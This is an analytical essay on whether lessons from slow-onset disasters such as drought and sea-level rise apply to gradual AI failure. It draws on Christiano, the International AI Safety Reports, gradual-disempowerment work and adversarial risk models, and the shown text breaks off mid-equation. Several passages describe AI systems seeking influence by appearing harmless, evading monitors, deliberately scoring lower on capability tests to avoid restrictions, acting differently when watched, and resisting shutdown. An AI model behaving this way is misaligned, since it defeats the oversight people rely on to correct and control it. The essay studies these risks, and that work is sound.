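# Gradual AI failure and the limits of natural-disaster precedents

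## Slow-onset disasters and gradual AI failure

A slow-onset disaster, such as drought or sea-level rise, builds over months to decades and has no single moment of impact. Gradual AI failure is a hypothesised loss of human control or welfare that builds up in a similar way, through many small steps in the use of artificial intelligence. Some AI safety researchers use slow-onset disasters to reason about gradual AI failure. Governments have long dealt with droughts and rising water and have learned what tends to go wrong when harm comes slowly, so part of that experience might carry over. The obvious worry is that an AI system, unlike a drought, might react to the people who measure it or fight it.

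### Drought, sea-level rise and the parts of risk

Most of the vocabulary for slow-onset disasters comes from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR's *Definition* describes a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time" and gives drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. Its examples of sudden-onset disasters are earthquakes, flash floods and chemical explosions. UNDRR's *Fast forwarding disaster tracking system to slow-onset events* adds that slow-onset events have no clear start or end, which makes their impact hard to assess.

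A drought at first looks like any other dry spell, so climatologists track it with indices such as the Palmer index, which compares rainfall with the amount of water the atmosphere could draw out of the ground. Using that index, Barichivich, Osborn and colleagues, in *Monitoring global drought using the self-calibrating Palmer Drought Severity Index*, found that drought of at least moderate intensity affected 22–25% of the world's land during 2025. The figure depends on the index, and a separate analysis covered in Down To Earth's *The new normal* arrived at roughly 30%. That analysis also found that the atmosphere's demand for water is overtaking lack of rain as the main driver of drought, so a hazard can change in character without reacting to anyone.

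Sea-level rise is slower still. Global mean sea level rose by 2.65 mm a year between 1993 and 2011 and by 4.75 mm a year between 2012 and 2025, according to *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), the annual survey by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). At the newer rate, the sea rises a little under five centimetres in a decade, too little for someone on a beach to notice. A single year's figure can also be misleading. Natural variability held back the rise in 2025, even though the ocean kept warming and the glaciers kept losing mass, according to WMO's *State of the Climate* (2026).

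Disaster researchers break the risk from such events into three parts, and *Hazard*, a page on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, writes them as a product: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A hazard is the source of possible harm. Exposure means the people and things in its way, which for the sea includes the nearly 11% of the world's population who live on low-lying coasts. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt them if it reached them. The formula is more a schema than a calculation, but it shows that shrinking any of the three shrinks the risk. A city that cannot stop the sea can still reduce its exposure by moving its hospital uphill, or its vulnerability by putting the hospital's generators on the roof.

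UNDRR's *Definition* of a hazard allows that sea-level rise, like deforestation and soil degradation, may be better called a driver of hazard than a hazard. Much of the damage from sea-level rise happens during storm surges, which start from a higher sea than they would have fifty years earlier. A slow process can end in a sudden event, as in one of the AI scenarios below.

### The lessons under test

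In theory slow hazards are easier to manage than sudden ones, because there is time. In practice people often ignore them until they turn into emergencies, according to UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*. Jiménez Alonso, in *Slow onset disasters*, puts the difficulty down to a perceived lack of urgency. Seven pieces of practical advice for slow hazards are candidates for transfer to AI:

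- Watch indicators such as soil moisture or tide height, because there is no moment of impact to serve as an alarm.
- Project from past records, using long series of observations to estimate how likely each future event is and what it would cost.
- Act early, while measures are still cheap and the damage is still reversible.
- Adjust in stages, starting with modest measures and fixing in advance the measured value (the trigger point) at which the next one is due.
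- Reduce vulnerability, since people can strengthen houses, water supplies and incomes even where they cannot stop the hazard.
- Publish risk information, so that households, insurers and officials can see the danger and prepare for it.
- Expect people to get used to decline, because they tend to judge each year against the one before and not against the distant past.

PreventionWeb advises disaster planners to consider events that could occur as well as those that have.

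### Christiano's two forms of failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early and much-discussed account of gradual AI failure. Christiano thought failure would probably differ from the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overwhelms everyone. His account assumes that researchers have not solved "intent alignment" (getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want) and that progress is slow enough for society to deploy AI broadly before things go wrong. If progress is very fast, he expected something closer to the stereotype.

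The first form of gradual failure begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but badly for goals like actually preventing crime. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. People respond by building proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. These help for a while, but eventually improving the proxy no longer achieves what people wanted. A police force that optimises for few complaints and a high reported sense of security ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Legislation optimised for seeming to address problems ends up weakening the public's ability to perceive them.

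At first people notice and repair the proxies. But as the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand them to automated trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure. Eventually the combined effect of millions of optimising systems works against large attempts at reform. Christiano doubted that there would be a discrete point at which a consensus recognised that things had gone badly wrong. People would get richer for some time, and educated observers could reasonably disagree about whether AI systems served worse purposes than company shareholders or corrupt officials do. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He called this outcome "going out with a whimper".

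In the second form, training might produce policies (ways of behaving) that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of candidate policies and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that tends to expand its own influence, and is sophisticated enough to do so by performing well in training, would get a high score. A policy that simply does what its designers wanted would also score well, so the score cannot distinguish the two. Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking policies would turn up. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies policies gradually, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

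Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to root out, because if people give more power to AI systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. To suppress the behavior, people would need some advantage in knowledge over the systems. Early on, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful and look harmless, earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. People would fix the small failures that occurred. Christiano concluded that a society good at fixing small failures might never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

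The end could then be abrupt. Once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off a cascade, the "bang" in contrast to the other form's "whimper". It might also come without visible destruction, for instance when military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. Both forms build up gradually, but only the "whimper" also ends gradually, while the "bang" resembles a slow rise in sea level that ends in a sudden storm surge. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a system whose proxy has broken down can look like one that was never pursuing the proxy.

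Some readers took these scenarios to be gentler than they are. In the comments below the essay, Carl Shulman objected that its phrasing leads people to imagine a future without robot armies. He argued that by that stage any effective army would be robotic, and humans could not defeat it even if they united. Wei Dai thought AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to capture most of the probability, and that a vivid story might draw attention away from the others. Both points limit what a comparison with drought could cover, even if the comparison holds.

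In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that by the time AI systems do most of the work in the world, people have no other options to fall back on, and the collective system they have built could stop them from undoing the change.

### Passive and active loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes "passive" from "active" loss of control. In the passive case, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing the systems because they trust them and nobody requires checks. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. In the active case, AI systems undermine human control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves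 difficult to shut down.

The wording changed a year later. The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers only active loss of control, and only its most severe versions, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Passive loss of control is now described in a footnote, as broad adoption of AI undermining human control "through over-reliance on AI for decision-making or other important societal functions". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps both cases in one definition. The terminology is generally unsettled, and related ideas have names such as "gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative" risk.

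The passive case looks more like a drought, and researchers have studied it less. The existing evidence concerns individuals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, and an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The report calls the possibility that effects of this size add up across a society highly speculative, and says that methods for measuring it are lacking.

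For the active case, the *Singapore Consensus* of August 2026 reports that today's systems use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that these systems could cause a full loss of control.

Christiano's first and second forms correspond only loosely to passive and active loss, respectively. In the first, people start by delegating, and reforms eventually meet resistance that no single system planned. The second involves a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, but for most of the story people willingly hand over influence because the system is useful. An observer in the middle of either story might see the same increase in delegation and the same good results.

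### Passive, adaptive and strategic sources

Whether the lessons carry over may depend less on speed than on how the source of harm responds to people. A passive source, such as the rising sea, does not change in response to observation or resistance. An adaptive source changes under pressure through selection, without planning, as bacteria do when antibiotics kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply. A strategic source acts on what it believes its opponents know and will do, as an army does. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew a similar contrast when he wrote of two devils.

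In "passive loss of control," the word "passive" describes people, who give control away, while in "passive source" it describes the thing that harms them. A passive loss of control can have an adaptive source, as in Christiano's first form, where people give control away to systems that trial and error keeps reshaping.

UNDRR's list of slow-onset disasters includes epidemic disease as well as sea-level rise, and pathogens adapt. UNDRR's definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict, which is the clearest case of a strategic source of harm.

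Sceptics of the comparison suspect that an AI system differs from a drought in three ways. One is that AI may adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how penalising models for evading oversight can instead produce models whose outputs evade the monitoring. If that happens widely, past records describe a system that has since changed, and each stage of a staged response changes the problem the next stage must address.

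AI may also conceal its influence, which would most directly affect the monitoring of indicators. In some experiments, models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. This kind of concealment does not require a plan. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 gives the example of a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa, and which learns to stay off only when the owner is home.

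The third suspected difference is that AI may shape perception, including people's perception of AI. The 2026 edition cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. Drought doesn't influence people's beliefs about drought in this way. Publishing risk information assumes that the public can get it through channels the hazard doesn't influence, and the expectation that people get used to decline assumes that nothing speeds up that adjustment.

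## The case that the precedents hold

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could gradually lose control of their societies "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems, even while each system does what its owner asked. If that is right, the obvious objection to comparing AI with drought, that AI systems could plot against people and a drought cannot, is much weaker.

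### How people could lose influence without a power grab

Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues thought it probably matters more that these systems run on human labour and judgement, and so cannot neglect people beyond a certain point. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

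The mechanism is clearest in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so people mostly produce things for other people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. AI might compete with them at nearly every cognitive task, in which case most people would lose their wages and, as a result, their influence as consumers. The shift could start before AI can do the work, because someone who expects AI to take over a skill has less reason to spend years learning it. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage data would be falsely reassuring.

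Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and practices spread from person to person, and one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. That limit weakens if AI systems produce, pass on and consume much of what circulates. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

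States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its force from autonomous weapons would need far fewer citizens. The closest historical precedent is the "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar income and can listen less to its citizens because it hardly taxes them. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit said that such states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. The precedent is partial, since an oil state still needs people to guard and run it.

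Harmful influence can spread through the same channels that healthy parts of society might use to repair the others, such as government regulation of markets and voters' control over governments. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one part of society can also shift it to another. If people lose their wages to AI and the government supports them out of taxes on AI profits, the economic damage is smaller, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Similarly, giving the state power to police AI-made culture lets it influence what citizens understand about the world.

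Kulveit and colleagues described a milder outcome in which people stay rich, or get richer, but can no longer direct where the economy goes. In their more severe outcome, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process more briefly. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as a burden and delegate more. Delegation weakens people's ability to decide for themselves, until they can't contest what the machines decide. None of this requires malice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly denies that dependence must end this way. People depend on plenty of things they can still change. On that analysis, the existential danger begins when people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement.

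### Small harms and a final trigger

Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that might never produce a crash. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposed an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This is a little like Christiano's "bang", but without influence-seeking systems behind it. She contrasted it with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe.

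She borrowed the steps from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A local disturbance spreads through links such as those between markets and government. Disturbances from different sources then amplify each other, and past some threshold a modest shock is enough to bring down the whole system. She describes the system as partly recovering at times while becoming more fragile overall. In disaster research terms, the small harms raise vulnerability, so the last hazard need not be extraordinary.

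She illustrated this with a thought experiment set in 2040, whose figures are assumptions rather than forecasts. Fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals get into homes and infrastructure through networked household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, distrust hinders repairs, and riots and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

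Kasirzadeh called the accumulative view "structurally akin" to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly. She also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had contrasted the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons through a scientific breakthrough with climate change, which he described as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world".

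The comparison is apt for how causes add up, though tonnes of carbon dioxide add up in a way that lost jobs and faked videos do not. But it doesn't establish that the causes are passive. In the same passage, Kasirzadeh offered a second comparison, the accumulation of nuclear weapons, which states build in response to one another. Her 2040 scenario also has opponents, since somebody orchestrates the attack on the power grids and the manipulative AI assistants adjust to how people respond. The accumulative hypothesis does make the opponent less important, because a society made so fragile by accumulated harms might fall to a natural disaster instead.

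Critics might object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and pointed to COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but much weaker evidence that the world would fail to recover.

### Which disaster lessons would follow

If these arguments are right, several of the seven lessons carry over with little change. Acting early matters even more than it does for drought, because each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist. Reducing vulnerability is close to the centre of the accumulative hypothesis, as is the expectation that people get used to decline, which Kasirzadeh expressed with the image of the boiling frog.

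Watching indicators also carries over from natural disasters to AI, though somebody has to invent the measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. Kasirzadeh wanted a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole system. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND proposed tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions the system handles. He thought the trend in these measures mattered more than any single reading.

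Trigger points are harder to set. A water manager can decide in advance the reservoir level at which restrictions begin, but nobody has a comparable number for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting them to later work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, even within military AI. Projecting from past records has a related problem, since no society on record could do without its people.

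### Benefit at every step

Each step of AI adoption helps someone, usually the person who decides to take it, whereas almost nobody gains from a drought. Boudreaux told Homeland Security Newswire that losing agency might feel like a convenience or a relief. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state which has handed much of its administration to AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services while its citizens lose their say in it.

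Burning fuel similarly heats homes and moves goods, while the damage is a by-product that arrives later and often somewhere else. This makes climate change a better precedent than drought, for reasons that have little to do with speed. Preparing for a drought means spending money on wells and reservoirs, but no industry defends the drought. People who want to slow a useful technology have to ask others to give something up, and those others can organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues noted that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits.

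Two of the lessons also change when AI brings benefits. The usual measures of success may show real improvement for years, which makes warnings less persuasive. "Getting used to decline" also poorly describes someone whose life is getting better. A farmer who accepts a dry year as normal has lowered her standards, whereas a manager who lets software choose her suppliers may have better suppliers, even though she has lost something that her accounts don't record.

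Handing some decisions to AI may be worth the loss of human control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, objects to treating every such handover as bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let AI systems decide could be a grave mistake if they really did serve human interests. Deciding which parts to keep is a large part of the problem with AI, unlike with a drought. Kulveit and colleagues' first open question is how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement.

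The climate precedent is also less encouraging than it first looks. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026), an investor in Australian AI companies, compared AI risk with climate change. He argued that climate change can be tracked through thermometers, satellites, ice cores and an international scientific panel, while AI has no equivalent of any of these. He proposed a similar panel for AI that would report perhaps every six months. He worried mainly about misaligned AI, not gradual loss, but the lack of instruments affects both. He also judged that even the climate response, after forty years of work, was not enough.

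### Safeguards under competition

CBS News illustrated the pressure to adopt AI with a fictional firm, Hammer Co. Its chief executive knows the workers and their families and doesn't want to dismiss them. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers only want a cheap hammer, so the chief executive must replace the staff or lose the business. Keeping people in charge was a safeguard of sorts, and it disappears without anyone intending to remove it. An army that leaves decisions to people faces the same choice when its enemy uses faster machines.

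Laws might preserve human influence where a single firm can't, by requiring human oversight of important decisions or restricting what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues expected such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Countries that keep strict limits may also fall behind those that don't, leaving people with the least influence in the most powerful economies. Wide adoption would help, so they thought success would depend on international coordination.

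The process could begin well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that people will first compete with others who work with AI assistants. If those who have assistants outperform those who don't, but their work drifts away from human values, a growing share of important work will no longer reflect those values.

A dyke costs a town money, but a town that doesn't build one suffers the flood itself. Competition instead penalizes whoever keeps a safeguard. Climate policy has a mild version of this problem, since a country that taxes carbon can lose factories to one that doesn't, but a town protecting itself from the sea doesn't face it.

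Competition removes the firms and states that keep costly safeguards and leaves the ones that drop them. This selection requires no planning, and it makes the source of harm adaptive even if no AI system ever hides anything or has goals. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think gradual failure doesn't need a strategic opponent, but none to think it behaves like a passive hazard, and their own account of competition suggests that it wouldn't.

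### Disputes over the preconditions

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people would lose influence, but not everyone. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital and receive the income from it. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained. The likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The notes also question whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had lost control themselves, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. The notes include a guess that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

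Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They cited the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite a strong starting position. Taxing AI to support people makes citizens more dependent on the state, as described earlier. Defenders of the argument have added that owning something in name may not bring control over it. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Sceptics answered that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not gradually. The sceptics' account of the history is more accurate, but it doesn't refute the point about ownership.

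Concentrated power would still be a gradual failure for most people, and the notes accept that it could arise without anyone planning it, if elites let markets and competition run. But it would leave a small group with a strong interest in preserving the situation, and disaster planners don't usually have to negotiate with people who benefit from the disaster. The notes also try to construct the strongest version of universal disempowerment, and report that it was more convincing than expected. In that version, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and people gradually come to accept AI systems pursuing their own goals.

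Another objection is that people may resist these changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, treating the public as onlookers, and assuming that AI spreads at roughly the same pace everywhere. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike over AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals who are better at organising. Jedlička therefore expected the path to branch, reverse or jump, and to differ between the United States, Europe and China.

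Both accounts discuss resistance, so the charge that they leave it out is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution but expect automated surveillance and policing to make it harder. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account this only brings more of it. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His point that people act on what they expect is more damaging to the comparison with drought, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widely believed forecast of disempowerment might start a movement that prevents it.

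By late 2026 the idea of gradual disempowerment had spread well beyond AI safety circles. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks the abilities of AI-driven robots, told CBS News that it was his top worry. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell recommended "strategic friction", which means deliberately keeping people involved at set points in an automated process. This safeguard is sensible, but it is the kind that Hammer Co.'s competitor would leave out.

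*The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes a common but mostly unspoken belief that people will inevitably lose their leading place in the world. The essay argues that this could happen even if every decision to delegate made sense and no AI system rebelled. Some object that humans have no control to lose because they don't control the world today. The essay agrees that there is no "we" that decides what happens, but replies that humans collectively still have more influence over the planet than anything else does, and that they could lose this influence. It denies that the loss is inevitable, but admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside far more capable machines.

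## The case that an opponent is not a hazard

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require an opponent, but Christiano's second form of failure involves influence-seeking systems that look useful and harmless until people can no longer stop them. Anyone who worries about such systems has a reason to distrust the whole comparison with drought, because methods that work against nature can make things worse against an opponent. People who study war and terrorism have debated this for decades and have quantified parts of it.

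### Wiener's two devils

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, described the scientist as playing a game against disorder, and asked which of two kinds of devil the opponent is. The Augustinian devil is only an absence of order, "the measure of our own weakness". Finding it out may take everything people have, but once they have done so they have more or less beaten it, because it won't change its methods to confuse them. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it keeps its strategy secret and changes it at the first sign that someone has worked it out. It also bluffs, like a poker player, partly to win an occasional hand with bad cards and partly so that the other side can never be certain it isn't bluffing.

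Wiener classed nature with the first devil because it is hard to decode but doesn't invent new ways of jamming the signal. He also had some experience with opponents who adapt. For part of the Second World War, he worked on a theory of prediction for anti-aircraft guns, whose targets had pilots who could try to evade fire.

Studying nature and playing against an opponent reward different habits. A physicist can repeat an experiment for years without nature adapting to it, so one success makes up for any number of failures. A chess player who makes one mistake against an alert opponent loses. Wiener wrote that scientists are governed by their best moments and chess players by their worst, and that he had done good work in science while carelessness kept ruining his chess. He also thought that scientists were easy to fool in war and politics because they were used to treating the opponent as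 honourable.

A drought is Augustinian in this sense because climatologists can publish the Palmer index, and farmers can use it to plan, without making the next drought any harder to detect.

### Estimates that change the risk

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States created a Department of Homeland Security and had to decide how to spend its money. The national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, which gives each possible event a probability and a consequence and combines them. Engineers had developed it for accidents in nuclear reactors. For terrorism the usual formula was

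risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequence if it does.

Disaster researchers calculate risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that a similar formula for terrorism risk can fail because the source of harm makes decisions.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He carries out the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero because he learned the ranking. A different attacker, who has no idea what will work, might simply attempt whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The ranking would then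 be accurate only because he followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts could produce the same ranking in both cases, and they couldn't tell from it which attacker they faced.

Secrecy would prevent both of these failures, but not the next one. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Everyone agrees at the start that plan A has a 0.3 chance of working and plan B a 0.6 chance, and that either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, whatever the death toll, so B looks like his obvious choice and heavy protection against B looks like the obvious reply.

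Now suppose the attacker investigates B thoroughly enough to learn whether it would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and goes ahead. With probability 0.4 he learns that it wouldn't and switches to A, which works with probability 0.3. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's original figures were all correct, but they didn't include the effect of what the attacker would later learn.

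The same arithmetic gives the expected deaths for attackers who can learn more or less than this one. The last row assumes that an attacker chooses A if they find that both plans would work.

| What the attacker can learn first | No protection | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
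| Whether each plan would work | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't calculate a single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommended choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means light protection against both. That choice leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker can learn nothing, and 198,000 fewer if he can learn everything.

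They also described the last row as the lowest risk of the three, because an attacker who knows that neither plan would work doesn't attack. This seems wrong on their own numbers. There are fewer attacks, but every one succeeds, so the expected deaths are no lower than in the row above and are much higher if the defender has protected only against B.

The probability of success also depends on when the attacker decides to act. Brown and Cox imagined conditions that change from day to day and an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches a threshold he has set. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, so he waits longer and succeeds more often. For example, if each day's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds three times in four. With a threshold of 0.99, he waits a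 hundred days on average and succeeds 199 times in 200.

A quiet month practically rules out the first attacker, but it would still happen about three times in four if the second, more patient attacker were present. A quiet record is therefore the weakest evidence against the attacker who is most likely to succeed. Thirty quiet years on a river do justify a lower estimate of the flood risk, because a river doesn't choose when to flood. Christiano's fear that society would never get a medium-sized failure as a warning follows the same logic as the case of the patient attacker, but nobody knows whether the systems he describes exist.

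### What past records can predict

Of the lessons from natural disasters, projecting from past records is the one least suited to an opponent. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) compared risk analysis for natural hazards and terrorism. Analysts of natural hazards usually have large historical datasets, a partial understanding of the physics and decades of experience in checking their methods. Analysts of terrorism have sparse data about opponents who keep changing what they do, and the review concluded that such records would rarely support valid estimates of how often attacks will occur or how often they will succeed. Analysts also can't simply multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence to calculate the risk from an opponent, because the three factors depend on one another. Attackers look for targets that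 are both vulnerable and valuable, so strengthening one target changes the probability of an attack on the others.

Even a long record can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox invented one with more than two thousand attacks of two types:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
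| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row. Type A seems to succeed four times as often, so the defender strengthens defences against it. But B is easier for both groups, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly used it. Attackers who switch from A to B will succeed about twice as often as before.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and it can also occur in data on floods or diseases. The 91% figure is also based on only eleven attacks. But with an opponent, the defender's response to the record drives attackers towards the option that the record made look safe.

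Historical records are sometimes inadequate for estimating the risk of natural hazards too. The National Research Council described California's Sacramento-San Joaquin delta, where fragile nineteenth-century levees protect farmland below sea level. The aqueduct that carries 60% of the Los Angeles region's fresh water starts there. An earthquake could breach the levees and let in salt water, and if that happened after the spring melt, deliveries might not resume for nine months. Nobody has seen this happen, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk, and the review compared the difficulty to that of analysing terrorism.

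The comparison is fair about missing data, but the delta is an easier problem. Engineers can study the soil, the levees and the fault separately, and what they learn remains true after they repair a levee, so further observation reduces their ignorance. An opponent can change its behavior in response, so further observation may only give a better description of its past behavior.

Gradual AI failure combines both problems. It has no precedent, so the delta's problem applies in full. Existing records describe earlier AI systems, and if systems behave differently under test, as some already have in experiments, longer records won't necessarily be better. JASON, a group that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events which have never occurred, and that reliable models would have to address smaller pieces that can be tested,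 a conclusion the National Research Council cited. For AI, such pieces might include how quickly hospitals adopt a diagnostic system or how often doctors overrule it. Analysts can reasonably project these figures from past records, at least for a few years. Past records give very little help in estimating the probability that people lose control of their society.

### Where to put the protection

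An opponent changes what a defender should do as well as what a defender can predict. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared two versions of a problem in which a defender divides limited protection among several sites. The best policy is to concentrate protection where it does the most good if chance decides which site is hit, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent decides. The common practice of dividing protection proportionally was not optimal in either case.

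An example with two sites shows why an opponent is not a hazard. A strike on the first site causes damage of 100, and a strike on the second causes 80. The defender has one unit of protection, which reduces the damage by 60 if it all goes to the first site or by 40 if it all goes to the second. If the unit is split, each site's reduction is proportional to its share. If a hazard is equally likely to strike either site, putting all the protection on the first gives an expected loss of (40 + 80) / 2 = 60, the lowest possible. An opponent who saw this arrangement would strike the second site and cause damage of 80.

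To do better, the defender has to make the two sites equally unattractive. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the general rule. Write *b* for the damage at a site without protection, *a* for the damage that one unit of protection removes there, and *θ* for the damage that remains at every protected site. Each site whose *b* is greater than *θ* then receives (*b* − *θ*) / *a* units, and the defender chooses *θ* so that the total uses up the supply. In the example,

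(100 − *θ*) / 60 + (80 − *θ*) / 40 = 1,

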